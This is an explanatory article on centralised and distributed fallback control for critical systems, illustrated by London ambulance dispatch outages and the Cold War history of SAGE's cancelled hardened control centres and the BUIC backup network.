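# Centralised and distributed fallback control for critical automated systems

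## What is a fallback control architecture?

A fallback control architecture is the arrangement that keeps a critical automated system under control when its usual controller breaks down, is attacked or is found to be unsafe to leave running. Power grids, aircraft, air traffic control and large computing services depend on one. The *primary controller* directs the system in normal operation, and the *fallback* controls it when the primary controller cannot or must not. Either can be a person, a trained team, a computer program or an *AI controller*, meaning an AI system whose outputs direct actions in the world, with or without human approval.

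Designers can protect one central controller, build a second one like it, or distribute smaller backups that do less but are harder to lose all at once. The planners of SAGE, the computerised air defence system that North America ran from 1958, argued over this choice with large budgets at stake. An ambulance service is a smaller example that is easier to picture.

### When the dispatch computer stops

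London's ambulance control rooms run on a computer-aided dispatch system, a program that tracks emergency calls and vehicles and helps staff decide which crew goes where. According to the London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), the program became unusable at 00.30 on 1 January 2017. An upgrade eighteen months earlier had stopped a database "Recycle Bin" from emptying properly, and under that night's load the process managing the bin used up all the computing resources. The service regularly takes more than 2,500 calls between midnight and six on New Year's Day, compared with 700 or 800 on an ordinary night.

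The fallback was a paper system, in which call handlers triaged patients from a card index that follows the same rules as the software. Engineers call the transfer of control from a primary controller to a fallback *failover*. In London it worked in that staff kept answering calls and sending crews, but they could not keep up. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy with their own New Year calls and offered limited help, so London began redirecting calls to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them. BBC News' *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds* put the longest waits for an ambulance at seven hours, and one call rang for nearly 25 minutes before anyone answered. The service's reviewers found that one patient who died had potentially received treatment late because of the call volume and the manual dispatching. An inquest had yet to be held.

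*Degraded operation* means running, according to a plan, with less capacity, information or coordination than normal. London's plan put the sickest patients first and sent some low-risk callers to a telephone advice line. Without such a plan, how long people waited would depend on when they called rather than how sick they were.

Technicians restored the computer within 90 minutes. Returning to normal service took another four hours because staff had to enter the paper records into the program while new calls kept arriving. Returning control to the primary controller after repair is called *failback*, and it is easy to leave out of a design. One later remedy in London was a unique number on each paper form, which staff could copy into the call log instead of matching calls to records afterwards.

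Four months later, the service deliberately switched to paper for maintenance on a quiet night in April. The update failed, and staff stayed on paper until 13.30 the next day, with no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. The method was the same as in January, but demand was far lower. Any claim that a fallback is adequate must therefore state the load it has to handle. Heavy load also helped to bring the computer down in January, and a failure of that sort tends to happen just when a slower fallback is least able to cope.

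### Control before a failure and control after it

Arguments about central and distributed control often conflate two choices: where to place control during normal operation, and where to place it once the primary controller is unavailable.

A fallback control architecture can be organised differently from the system it replaces. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used distributed backups for a centralised system when its 911 system went down one Thursday evening in 2026. It sent emergency calls to the ordinary business lines of its local patrol stations until the next morning, according to CBS News' *911 LA County Sheriff's Department system restored after overnight outage*. Oakland, California, used another centre as its fallback. The county sheriff's office took over all the city's emergency calls and relayed the details to dispatchers who had moved to the fire department, according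 to CBS News' *Oakland 911 system goes down, calls rerouted to Alameda County*. A distributed system can also have a centralised fallback. For example, ambulance stations could each choose their own vehicles on a normal day, with a regional desk ready to take over for any station that loses power.

Showing that a central dispatch computer is vulnerable therefore does not show that everyday dispatch should be local, because local backups may be enough. However, the choices of everyday system and fallback affect each other. A local fallback needs skilled people and working equipment, and both can decline under a central system. When London first attempted full automation, in October 1992, ambulance stations lost their habit of deciding which crew to send. On the day the system went live, control room staff also sat in unfamiliar positions with no paper backup, according to South West Thames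 Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

### Why designers centralise anyway

The process that the 1992 computer replaced shows what a centre is for. A call taker wrote the details on a form and put it on a conveyor belt. A colleague collected the forms, looked for duplicates and passed each one to an allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city. The allocator chose a vehicle using notes on each one's location, and a dispatcher telephoned the station or asked the radio operator to call the crew. The standard allowed three minutes for the whole process. A computer holding every call and every vehicle position could do it in under one minute in simple cases, and could send the nearest free ambulance from any station.

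Chandan (2013), in *Decentralized Thermal Control of Building Systems*, describes a trade-off between optimal performance and robustness in heating and cooling large buildings. A single controller with readings from every room and a full model of how heat moves between them could, in theory, keep everybody comfortable using the least energy. If designers instead split the building into clusters whose controllers do not communicate, each controller acts without information about neighbouring clusters, and Chandan expects performance to worsen as the building is split further. However, splitting the building confines the effects of a faulty sensor to one cluster, whereas under central control the same fault can distort the commands to every room. Chandan looks for a degree of decentralisation between these extremes that balances performance and robustness well.

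Engineering work on where to place a controller suggests that distribution does not always reduce performance. In *Deployment Architectures for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Tseng and Anderson (2019) laid out one control rule in four ways, from fully central to fully distributed. The rule compares each new reading with what the previous readings and commands predicted, then computes every command as a weighted sum of the recent discrepancies. All four layouts issue the same commands, because a weighted sum is the same whether one machine adds it up or many machines each add a part. The layouts differ in what they need and how they fail. Losing the central machine disables the whole system, while the distributed layouts can keep working after losing some nodes, though the operator may have to adjust the weights to maintain performance.

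Distributed fallback control needs more memory and communication than centralised control. For a system with 100 sensors, 100 actuators and a ten-step record of past discrepancies, their formulas give about 121,000 stored numbers for the central layout, 151,000 for the leaner distributed layout and 240,000 for the simpler distributed one. Each node in a distributed layout also has to exchange data with many others, unless the designer can limit the exchange to neighbouring nodes. *Synthesis to Deployment* (Tseng and Anderson, 2020) extended the comparison to controllers that work from partial measurements.

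Together with Chandan's clusters, this shows that the advantage of central control comes from having information about the whole system. A single site is the easiest way to gather that information, but distributed controllers can match central control if they communicate constantly. If they don't, or if the links fail, they make worse decisions. In both examples, the centre that gathers all the information is also where one fault, one bomb or one bad reading can affect the whole system.

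### Four ways to lose a controller

What a fallback has to do depends on how the primary controller was lost, and the four main cases have little in common.

Random faults, such as a worn-out disk or a program meeting a condition that nobody tested, are the most familiar. *6G Resilience*, a white paper on future mobile networks (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), uses the standard engineering terms: a *fault* is a flaw in the system, an *error* is the wrong internal state it produces, and a *failure* is the resulting departure from the correct service. The fault in London's ambulance dispatch software was present for eighteen months before it delayed any ambulances. Random faults are not directed at the fallback, but they can still affect it. On the night of the London failure, the service had two control rooms open, at Waterloo and Bow, but still had to switch to paper because the fault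 was in the dispatch software and not in either building. When a single cause disables both the primary controller and its fallback, this is called a *common-cause failure*.

A deliberate attacker chooses when to strike and can also target the backup. The damage may be partial. Pseftis's *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident* describes a 2023 ransomware attack in Curry County, Oregon, that left the emergency centre able to take calls and use the radio but without computer dispatch, warrant checks or jail records. Dallas, attacked the same year, dispatched by radio using procedures its staff had practised, while the city checked about 1,900 police and fire devices before reconnecting them. Suspicion alone can lead officials to shut a system down. Vermont took its shared police dispatch and records system offline after the supplier reported a possible breach, according to Police1's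 *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident*. Officials no longer trusted the system, although nobody had shown that it had stopped working.

Loss of communications can cut off a controller that still works. In Oakland, the dispatchers' screens froze, and they then found that every phone line and the internet were down too. More than an hour passed before the county took the calls. An ambulance crew that hears nothing cannot tell whether the control room or the radio link has failed. If only the link has failed, the control room may still be sending orders to everyone else, and starting a backup can cause *split brain*, in which two controllers each act as the one in charge. Two dispatchers then send two crews to one patient, or each assumes that the other has sent one.

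The hardest case is a controller that keeps running but gives wrong commands, as London's ambulance dispatch system did on 26 and 27 October 1992. The inquiry team set up by South West Thames Regional Health Authority concluded that the computer "did not fail in a technical sense" and mostly did what its designers had intended. But the design needed near-perfect information about each vehicle's location and status, which it didn't get because of radio congestion and late status reports. The poor data led to poor allocations and a backlog of exception messages for staff to clear. Ambulances came late, callers rang again, and many of the repeat calls went into the system as new ones. The computer had not crashed, so nothing triggered a failover. In such cases, a fallback can help only after someone judges that the working controller is doing harm.

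### Four designs

*Hardening* means protecting a controller so that it survives attack or damage. A hardened ambulance centre might have a reinforced building, its own generators, cables that leave by separate routes and a network with no path to the internet. Against the dangers its designers foresaw, this is the neatest answer, because the full service carries on and nobody has to attempt a failover. But Alves and colleagues argue that central systems can be made sturdy against known threats, such as predictable peaks in traffic, and still remain more exposed to surprises. They offer this as engineering judgement and do not measure it, but it fits the London cases, since a reinforced building would not have prevented the problem with the recycle bin. The builder also has to pay separately for protection against each foreseen threat, and the service still depends on one centre when an unforeseen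 one occurs.

A duplicate centre provides a spare in case the first one fails. The spare is called a *standby*, and engineers describe it as hot, warm or cold according to how quickly it can take over. A hot standby runs alongside the primary controller with current data. A warm one is on but has to catch up first, and staff have to start a cold one from scratch. Duplication preserves the full service if a machine or a building is lost. It costs about as much as a second centre and requires constant copying of data from one to the other, which can also spread bad data.

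A fallback also depends on the changeover. On 4 November 1992 a minor programming error crashed London's dispatch system. There was a backup server, but the automatic changeover to it, which nobody had tested adequately, failed, and the whole system went down. The system lacked adequate *coverage*, which is the probability that a person or machine detects the failure of the primary controller and that the failover then succeeds. With 90 per cent coverage, the backup fails to take over in one failure out of ten, however good it is. A duplicate controller gives almost no protection against wrong commands, because identical programs given identical data produce the same error.

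*Dispersal* spreads control over several sites so that no single loss removes all of it. Giving each site the full equipment of the centre would usually cost too much, so dispersed backups tend to do less. A patrol station with a telephone and a map can answer local calls, for example, but nobody there can balance ambulances across a county. An attacker has to hit many sites, and each site can keep working when the long-distance links are down. But coordination is harder, because two stations may respond to the same call or neither may, and there are more sites to power and staff and more people to train. Quality also varies. Vermont's state police expected every agency to have a backup system in operation but acknowledged that the plans would not all be the same.

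Spreading control across several sites also gives little protection if every site runs the same software. In 2017, London's two control rooms lost the dispatch program at the same time, and the paper system kept working because it used no software.

The last design has no substitute controller. Each vehicle or device has a *safe default*, the state it enters when no valid command arrives, such as stop, hold or continue. An ambulance crew that loses contact might finish with its current patient and then return to its station. When Atlanta's 911 system was failing, officials gave residents a default of this kind by telling anyone with an emergency to go straight to the nearest hospital, police precinct or fire station, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta 911 is down* reported. A safe default costs little to build and still works when every controller and link has failed. However, the system loses all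 coordination, and the designer has to choose in advance what "safe" means. Stopping is sensible for a lift, for example, but would be terrible for an aircraft in flight. A default also doesn't help when a controller is running but wrong, because the device will accept a harmful command that arrives on time and in the right format.

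## Why was the plan to harden SAGE's control centres cancelled?

Between 1958 and 1960 the US Air Force planned to put SAGE's main control centres into bunkers, then abandoned the idea before building any in the United States. The Department of Defense gave cost as its reason. But the Air Force estimated that hardening would add only about 12 per cent to the price of the system, so the dispute was also about what that money would buy.

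### How SAGE worked

SAGE was a network for finding Soviet bombers and steering weapons towards them. Long-range radars, and short-range ones that covered the gaps, sent their readings over telephone lines to a *direction centre*, a huge concrete blockhouse whose computer covered one sector of the continent. The computer combined the readings into a track for each aircraft, and officers at consoles decided which tracks were hostile and which weapon to use. The computer then worked out a course to the target and corrected it as the bomber moved, and the centre sent the instructions to the weapon. The weapons included fighter squadrons, the Air Force's BOMARC anti-aircraft missiles and the Army's shorter-range Nike missiles (Winkler and Webster, *Searching the Skies*, 1997). *Combat centres* each supervised the direction centres of several sectors.

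Before SAGE, controllers at individual radar stations watched a screen and talked pilots towards their targets by radio. The US Army had tried this method in 1935 with human lookouts instead of radar. SAGE moved the job to the direction centres, which removed a level of control. In normal operation, radar stations then only supplied data. The Air Defense Command (ADC), the part of the Air Force that ran the system, also reduced its regional divisions from 16 to seven by July 1960.

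Before SAGE, stations with their own controllers provided a crude fallback because they could keep fighting if headquarters was lost. SAGE removed this fallback to improve performance, much as London's ambulance service later did when it moved the choice of crews from its stations to a computer.

The Air Force had reason to want better performance. McMullen reports in the official history *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958* that some critics expected the manual network under construction in late 1950 to stop no more than 5 to 30 per cent of attacking bombers. In 1951 Project Charles, a study group under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed using high-speed digital computers. Its members rejected a British system of electronic displays, partly because it served only one radar or a few closely linked ones and could not control a battle over a wide area. A second group, meeting in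 the summer of 1952, estimated that existing and planned defences could destroy at most 20 per cent of attackers. It hoped to raise this to 60 or 70 per cent with earlier warning, automatic communications and better weapons.

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that spending on air defence ran into diminishing returns, that stopping a quarter of the attackers was already very good, and that the money might be taken from the bomber force that deterred an attack. Opposition within the government faded after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that August, and the National Security Council backed SAGE in October. The Air Force faced Vandenberg's argument again seven years later, when it had to decide whether to protect the control centres it had built.

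### Safety in numbers

The Air Force designed SAGE against bombers. In October 1952 General Benjamin Chidlaw, then head of ADC, had suggested designing the automated system against ballistic missiles instead, because he thought it would arrive too late to help with the immediate problem. By the time the first sector opened, in New York in June 1958, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and a Soviet missile able to reach North America looked likely. SAGE could not detect such a missile or direct anything against it. Its blockhouses were also large, conspicuous and above ground. As McMullen explains in *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965*, a handful of missiles could therefore cripple the defence against bombers.

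The designers had relied on having many direction centres to keep the system working. If one failed, its neighbours would take over its sector. The original plan had 32 direction centres. The Air Force built 21 above ground, and about half of those stood on or near bases that Soviet missiles would hit anyway.

With fewer centres, each loss left a larger gap and fewer neighbours to cover it. The siting was also a weakness, because an attack on a bomber base could destroy the direction centre beside it. Around ten of the 21 centres might therefore be destroyed without a single additional missile. Several neighbouring centres could also be destroyed within the same few minutes. The takeover arrangement needed a working centre next door, so it suited a breakdown or an isolated hit.

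### The Super Combat Centers

In the spring of 1958 IBM announced a computer that made bunkers look practical, because it used transistors instead of vacuum tubes and so could do more in much less space. On 27 May ADC's vice commander, Lieutenant General Roy Lynn, said that hardening deserved further study but that the command would continue to support a dispersed backup. Each small group of radar stations would have a computer to run the local battle if SAGE was out of action. IBM then claimed that its new machine could compute seven times as fast as the existing one, and within a month of Lynn's statement ADC was seeking support to buy a prototype.

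ADC completed its plan on 5 November 1958. It wanted 13 of the new computers. Ten would go in underground *Super Combat Centers*, nine in the United States and one in Canada. The other three would go to unhardened direction centres in the Miami, Albuquerque and Shreveport sectors, where building bunkers would have delayed the schedule by at least six months. Each Super Combat Center would supervise a division about 1,000 miles across, usually containing two to four direction centres, and would take over the work of any or all of them if they failed.

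Historians disagree about how much of the country a single bunker could cover. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues write in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that each of the nine American centres could fight the air battle anywhere in the country. McMullen, whose work they drew on, writes that the nine centres together could cover the country. McMullen's narrower account is probably right. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, took part in the planning, and its historical summary for July to December 1958 restricts each centre to sectors in its own division and to 20 long-range radars. One bunker therefore could not replace another. A division that lost its Super Combat Center would have to rely on whichever direction centres had survived, which ADC expected to limit control of the battle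 considerably.

A bunker's hardness is the blast pressure, above normal air pressure, that it can withstand. About five pounds per square inch destroys most houses. The 1958 plan set a minimum of 100 pounds per square inch for the Super Combat Centers, and a revision in June 1959 raised it to 200.

ADC estimated in November 1958 that the hardened system would cost $2.467 billion through fiscal year 1964, compared with $2.195 billion for the unhardened one already under construction. NORAD's summary confirms the difference of $272 million, which is net of the savings from scheduled vacuum-tube computers that the Air Force would no longer need.

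The totals for the two versions stop at the end of fiscal year 1964, in June. ADC expected to finish the last bunker that April, so they include almost none of the cost of running the completed hardened system. ADC had also concluded that bunkers able to survive and take over made a separate automatic backup unnecessary, and it left Lynn's dispersed computers out of the plan. The extra $272 million therefore paid for a fallback that an unhardened SAGE would still need, although this fallback depended on ten sites.

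The new computer and the bunkers were also proposed together. When NORAD asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to fund them in December 1958, it listed three weaknesses in the existing system: SAGE could not expand to meet future needs, its direction centres were vulnerable, and it could not fully integrate the Army's weapons. Only the vulnerability required bunkers. A better computer and new data equipment could have dealt with the other two weaknesses above ground.

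### From ten centres to none

Air Force headquarters objected to the cost, particularly because the plan would leave vacuum-tube computers for the older combat centres surplus. ADC offered to hold back two of those centres, which would avoid buying two of the computers. Headquarters approved the principle of hardening on 5 February 1959, before anyone had settled how hard the bunkers should be.

By April the Army's Corps of Engineers could not promise to finish the buildings in time, and the planners still disagreed about how much blast they should withstand. Headquarters had the whole plan rewritten. The new version, dated 19 June 1959, kept the ten Super Combat Centers, which would now supervise 27 sectors. The first would open in August 1963 and the last in July 1964. ADC recognised that opening ten centres within 11 months would cause major administrative problems, but it found no acceptable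 alternative. The new plan had no cost figures, so the $2.467 billion estimate is for bunkers with half the blast resistance that ADC was now demanding.

The Department of Defense made the revision obsolete on the day it appeared. That spring, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy had admitted at a budget hearing that he could not decide several questions about air defence, and Congress had demanded a plan. In the resulting Master Air Defense Plan, also dated 19 June, the department cut the number of Super Combat Centers from ten to seven and wanted them placed along the eastern, western and northern borders.

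ADC protested in July, with NORAD's support, that losing three centres would seriously weaken continental defence. Air Force headquarters agreed in September and took the case to the department, without success. In December headquarters announced that it could not pay for two of the centres from its fiscal year 1961 budget. Meanwhile, the department had suspended all equipment purchases for the programme until it completed a review.

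The reviewers finished around 1 February 1960 and recommended leaving the whole of SAGE unhardened because of the cost of hardening. ADC and NORAD replied on 12 February that an unhardened system would cost more than a hardened one. They conceded that the unhardened system would be ready by early 1964, while the hardened version would take until the middle of 1965, about a year later than ADC had promised the previous June.

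McMullen reports ADC and NORAD's claim about cost without the arithmetic behind it. The claim reverses ADC's estimate of November 1958, but both could be right. A calculation over more years would include running costs, and a fair price for the unhardened system would include a separate fallback. Whether ADC and NORAD counted either is unknown. Their claim is plausible, but the 1958 figures support the department, and those figures predate both the higher standard of protection and the longer delay.

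The Joint Chiefs approved the cancellation on 18 March 1960. On 30 March the Air Force told NORAD that it was cancelling every Super Combat Center because of "severe resource limitations coupled with higher priority military requirements".

### What the bunkers could have protected

The higher priorities were mostly a response to missiles. According to *Peak Deployment*, a history of the Army's air defence command, American intelligence had again lowered its estimate of the Soviet heavy bomber force. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that a future war would begin with missile attacks. The Pentagon was cutting most of its defences against bombers. It reduced the Air Force's planned 29 squadrons of BOMARC missiles to 16 in June 1959, and the number for the United States fell to eight in 1960. The Air Force also cancelled a new long-range fighter. Officials preferred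 to spend money on modernising existing weapons, and the bunkers were among the projects that would take too long and cost too much.

Soviet missiles thus made the control centres both easier to destroy and less worth saving. A hardened SAGE would have been useful mainly against bombers that arrived after a missile strike. Wainstein and colleagues describe such follow-up attacks as a likely role for Soviet bombers in the 1960s, so ADC had reason to prepare for them. But it was asking for hundreds of millions of dollars to defend against the bombers when the country had no defence against the missiles. Vandenberg's case for spending on deterrence was therefore stronger in 1960 than it had been in 1953.

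There was also a technical reason to doubt the bunkers: they protected against near misses, so their value depended on how accurately the enemy could aim. Wainstein and colleagues found that hardened command posts seemed sensible for a time because nuclear weapons tended to land well away from their targets. As the weapons improved, hardening became only marginally effective, and the officials responsible for the posts were slow to admit it. Wainstein and colleagues were describing the posts from which national leaders would direct a war, but the same reasoning applies to air defence bunkers. In 1959, ADC had to choose a level of protection for buildings that would open four to six years later and face the Soviet missiles of that time. The required resistance doubled within eight months, which suggests how uncertain that choice was. An attacker with only ten bunkers to destroy could also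 aim several missiles at each.

Even a bunker that survived might have had little to control. ADC planned to harden communications to at least 21 miles from each Super Combat Center, but the radars supplying a center could be hundreds of miles away. Those radars stood on the surface, as did the airfields of the fighters the center directed. In March 1961, while reviewing sites for a later backup system, Air Force headquarters named several radar stations that it did not expect to survive an attack, including Caswell in Maine and Fort Lawton in Washington state. ADC had arranged for radars and weapons to connect to the Super Combat Centers so that a bunker could replace a lost direction centre. Those connections would have been useless if the radars were destroyed or a missile cut the lines outside the hardened zone.

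Hardened control centres would still have depended on vulnerable radars and long-distance lines, so the extra money would have bought less protection. The unhardened system had the same weakness, and its control centres were exposed too. Hardening the radars and lines as well would have been a far larger project than the one ADC had costed.

Canada and the United States completed one underground SAGE centre, so the cancellation does not show that the bunkers were impossible to build. The centre, about 210 metres below ground at North Bay, Ontario, began operating in October 1963. Canada paid a third of the capital cost of the wider air defence programme that included it. North Bay used one of the old vacuum-tube computers, so going underground did not require the transistor machine that had prompted the discussion.

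In the United States the Air Force kept building the surface blockhouses and completed the basic network in December 1961, when the direction centre at Sioux City opened. It still needed a way to direct fighters if the blockhouses were lost. In the letter that cancelled the Super Combat Centers, headquarters had suggested that fighters could take off on warning of a missile attack and then follow instructions from 60 manually operated radar stations around the edge of the defended area. Controllers at those stations would have directed the fighters themselves, as they had before SAGE.

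## What could SAGE's dispersed backups do?

Three weeks after the Air Force suggested 60 manually operated radar stations, NORAD asked for a different fallback. Discussions between the two led to BUIC (Back-Up Interceptor Control), a network of small control centres at radar stations that could direct local air defence once SAGE's direction centres were lost. The first BUIC centres with computers could each follow 40 aircraft and direct ten interceptions at a time. Each could do only part of a direction centre's job, and the Air Force built far fewer than it had planned.

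### From full control to squadrons alone

SAGE already had a plan for operating in stages as it lost capability. McMullen mentions four "modes" for the unhardened system but describes only two. In Mode II, a direction centre took over a neighbour's sector. In Mode III, SAGE was out of action and groups of radar stations ran the battle locally. Mode I was presumably normal operation. Mode IV was probably squadrons acting alone, because in June 1961 the Air Force wanted a plan for moving from SAGE control to Modes III and IV.

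The 1959 plan for the Super Combat Centers divided the sequence into six "options". The fifth included a NORAD Control Center, which was a control room at a radar station.

| Option | What still works | Who directs the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bunker and its direction centres | The direction centres, under the bunker's supervision |
| 2 | The bunker only | The bunker, for the whole division |
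| 3 | A direction centre without its bunker | The direction centre, with much less scope |
| 4 | One of two neighbouring direction centres | The surviving centre, for both sectors |
| 5 | No part of SAGE | A NORAD Control Center, for a small area |
| 6 | No part of SAGE | Each interceptor squadron, for itself |

The largest drop in capability is between options 4 and 5. In options 1 to 4, a large computer combines the readings from many radars, and controllers can choose among weapons across a whole sector. In option 5, controllers see and control only a small area. In option 6, the squadrons have no direction from the ground, which also raises the question of who has authorised them to fire.

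Cancelling the bunkers removed option 2, the only arrangement in which one surviving site could run a whole division. If several neighbouring direction centres were lost together, the defence would now switch directly to local control.

In April 1960 NORAD therefore proposed using Mode III, with nine control centres that each defended an area about the size of a sector. The centres could direct fighters and the Army's Nike missiles, but NORAD was still looking for a way to control BOMARC missiles. Nine centres would also have covered less than half of SAGE's sectors. The Air Force accepted the idea but refused to supply equipment to send instructions to the weapons automatically, and it asked NORAD to study emergency backup as a whole.

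### The manual network

NORAD and ADC sent the Air Force four versions of a plan between July 1960 and April 1961. By the last version, the Department of Defense had cut its planned funding request for the first two years from $37 million to $23 million. NORAD called that version only a first step.

Meanwhile Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, had asked his research and engineering office whether to keep SAGE as planned, supplement it or close it. In May 1961 the office recommended keeping it as a "pre-battle system" to watch the sky in peacetime. It also recommended diverting much of the money intended for better radars to a backup that could survive an attack and be used in the war. On 5 June the department ordered the Air Force to proceed.

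BUIC I, the first phase, returned to the methods SAGE had replaced. Surveillance stations reported aircraft tracks, controllers at intercept stations guided fighters towards the aircraft, and a NORAD Control Center took charge of each group of stations. According to FortWiki's *BUIC System*, an online history of the programme, the control centres were to take command only if a direction centre failed and its neighbour could not take over. The network reached initial capability by 1 December 1962 and full operation in early 1963. It used equipment the Air Force already had, so it was ready years before any computerised backup.

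The backup network also had a gap in the north, because the Air Force never connected any Canadian radars to it. ADC had included Canadian radar stations in its plan of February 1962, although Canada had agreed to the backup only in principle. ADC's liaison officers in Ottawa warned that until Canada formally agreed, the plan "essentially stops at the border". Canada decided to join in February 1963, within weeks of the network's completion. The plan had called for 27 control centres, 37 intercept stations and 65 surveillance stations. McMullen lists 25, 28 and 44 in the finished network, about a quarter fewer in all.

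Bombers taking the northern route would cross Canada first. SAGE's controllers could follow them there with Canadian radars, but the manual controllers would have had to wait until the bombers came within range of stations in the United States. Those stations included Caswell in Maine and Charleston in South Carolina, which Air Force headquarters had not expected to survive.

### Seventy sites, 34, 29 or 22

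McNamara had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a general study of air defence, and in July 1961 they delegated it to NORAD. NORAD proposed what McMullen calls "a little SAGE to back up the big SAGE", with small transistor computers at 70 radar stations, 24 of them master centres and 46 associates. The manual network would serve until the computers were ready.

ADC thought 29 centres were enough. The two commands disagreed partly because NORAD had arranged its centres to match SAGE's sectors, whereas ADC had arranged its own to defend the bases of the country's long-range missiles. Air Force headquarters and the Department of Defense favoured 34, but NORAD would accept that number only as a start. By mid-October ADC had accepted 34 sites in the United States and agreed to follow the sector boundaries.

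NORAD and ADC still disagreed about connections. NORAD wanted every radar that was likely to survive to feed a control centre, and every radar in a sector with two centres to feed both, so that losing one centre would not waste its radars. The Air Force had limited each centre to five radars to keep the equipment small, simple and cheap, which gave up some of the benefit of having several centres. ADC's plan therefore connected only some radars to two centres.

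Canada objected that 34 sites would cost too much to operate and maintain. In December 1961 it recommended one per sector, or 22 for the continent, but conceded that this would make each site a more attractive target. ADC's formal plan of January 1962 kept the total at 34 but now included four Canadian sites in it. The Department of Defense approved 34 sites in March.

McMullen's history gives no estimate of how many centres would have survived an attack under any of these proposals. Without such an estimate, nobody could show that 34 centres were enough or that 70 were too many. The arguments he records are about coverage, equipment and running costs, so the approved number probably reflected what the department would pay for more than calculations of what an attacker could destroy.

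To help the sites survive an attack, Air Defense Command required each one to be at least 15 miles from any expected target. Each site also had to give good radar coverage and be close to interceptor bases, since control was of little use without weapons. The requirements for distance and for nearby fighters conflicted. According to the command's *Interceptor Dispersal 1961-1964*, 28 of its 41 interceptor squadrons shared bases with Strategic Air Command units or SAGE installations, which were likely targets.

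The distance rule protected a centre from missiles aimed at other targets, but not from missiles aimed at the centre itself. It therefore worked best while the Soviet Union had few missiles and more important targets. Even with the rule, the Electronic Systems Division, the part of the Air Force that bought the equipment, doubted that five of the sites would survive. One of the five, at Olathe in Kansas, stayed in the formal plan.

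### Inside a BUIC II site

Under the Air Force's specification for the second phase, BUIC II, one centre could handle data from five long-range radars, 40 tracks and ten simultaneous interceptions. Unlike the system proposed in 1960, it could also exchange tracks with other control centres and send instructions by data link to fighters and BOMARC missiles.

According to Burroughs Corporation's *Back Up Interceptor Control System (BUIC) Fact Sheet*, an operator began a track by touching a radar return on the screen with a light pen. The computer kept the track going by predicting the aircraft's next position and looking for a matching return. If the operator decided to act, the computer showed which interceptions were possible, the operator chose a weapon, and the computer produced the launch and guidance commands. Unlike controllers in the manual network, BUIC operators did not have to work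 out every course themselves.

The machine also had a small fallback of its own. Burroughs built it with two processors, six memory units and three input/output units, including spares, instead of adding a complete second computer. The spares ran tests while the other units did the work, and the program regularly saved the data it would need to restart. According to Burroughs, after an error the machine stopped, identified the faulty unit and resumed without it in about 15 to 30 seconds, during which a bomber flying at 600 miles an hour would cover 2.5 to 5 miles. The spares could replace a broken component, but a missile that destroyed the building would destroy them too.

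### Late computers and a weaker SAGE

The Air Force cut SAGE to pay for BUIC, its backup. In November 1961 it reduced its remaining purchases of one type of search radar from 17 to 12 and of one type of height-finding radar from 50 to 24. It also planned to modify 86 of its short-range radars instead of 136, and it asked ADC whether 50 such radars in the interior could be closed. Headquarters expected these and other reductions to free about $100 million. Some of the cuts also affected BUIC, because the backup centres depended on the same radar network as SAGE.

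When the Department of Defense approved BUIC II in March 1962, it expected the first sites to open in 1963 and the last in 1965. Burroughs was due to deliver the first set of equipment to North Truro, Massachusetts, in January 1964 but delivered it on 21 September. North Truro opened in September 1965, and FortWiki reports that all 13 sites eventually built were working by 1 April 1966.

The Electronic Systems Division's plan would have caused a further delay, leaving newly installed computers idle for four or five months while programmers finished the software. NORAD objected, and ADC's liaison office agreed but could not suggest a remedy.

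Installation created another problem because many of the computers were going to sites in the manual network, and fitting them would put manual control at a site out of use for four to seven months. In February 1963 NORAD tried to limit the disruption by sending the first computers, wherever possible, to stations that were not manual control centres. This priority lasted only about two months because SAGE was shrinking and several of the chosen sites no longer suited it. NORAD then asked for manual control to continue during installation, even with improvised equipment. In June ADC told the five affected divisions to keep manual control going for as long as possible and left them to work out how.

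In November 1962 McNamara proposed closing ten direction centres and 22 long-range radars, which would save $100 million a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the cuts too sharp and premature, and he settled for six centres and 17 radars, which President Kennedy approved. The closures weakened SAGE's ability to cover for a lost sector just as work on the new backup interrupted the old one.

### General Gerhart's warning

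In September 1963 Air Force headquarters told ADC to expect the loss of four more direction centres. General John Gerhart, who headed the Continental Air Defense Command, objected in a personal message on 11 October that these closures would end SAGE's ability to back itself up, apart from a limited expansion of the Bangor sector in Maine. BUIC II could not make up the difference. He expected it to have ten centres by mid-1965, able to control weapons across less than half of the network. At full capacity, the ten could control about 100 interceptions, or less than 10 per cent of the weapons available.

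The figure of 100 is ten centres multiplied by the ten interceptions each was specified to control. All 34 approved centres could have controlled 340 interceptions, or about a third of the weapons at most, and NORAD's 70 could have controlled 700. In his estimate, Gerhart also assumed that the enemy would destroy none of the ten centres.

But his percentage overstates the shortage in two ways. First, each centre could run up to ten interceptions at once and start another as soon as one finished, so over a long raid the centres could have used more than 100 weapons. Second, he compared the centres' capacity with the whole stock of weapons, much of which would be gone after a missile attack. Most of the squadrons shared bases with likely targets, although in the spring of 1961 the Air Force had ordered ADC to arrange for them to disperse in an emergency. If a third of the weapons survived,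 100 interceptions would occupy just under 30 per cent of them.

Even by that estimate, most of the surviving weapons would have had to wait for a free controller or operate without one. Gerhart also objected more broadly that the planners had designed BUIC II to support a complete SAGE, with direction centres that could cover for one another, and the department was removing those centres before the backup was ready.

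### Replacing SAGE with its backup

While Burroughs was still developing the BUIC II computer, planners began to ask whether an improved version could do SAGE's job. In the summer of 1962 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering organisation that advised the Air Force, studied a mobile design that put the computer in vans. Each control centre would have three locations about 25 miles apart, and the vans would move between them at random. An attacker would have to hit all three locations to be certain of destroying one computer. The design also raised the capacity of a centre to eight radars, 100 tracks and 20 interceptions.

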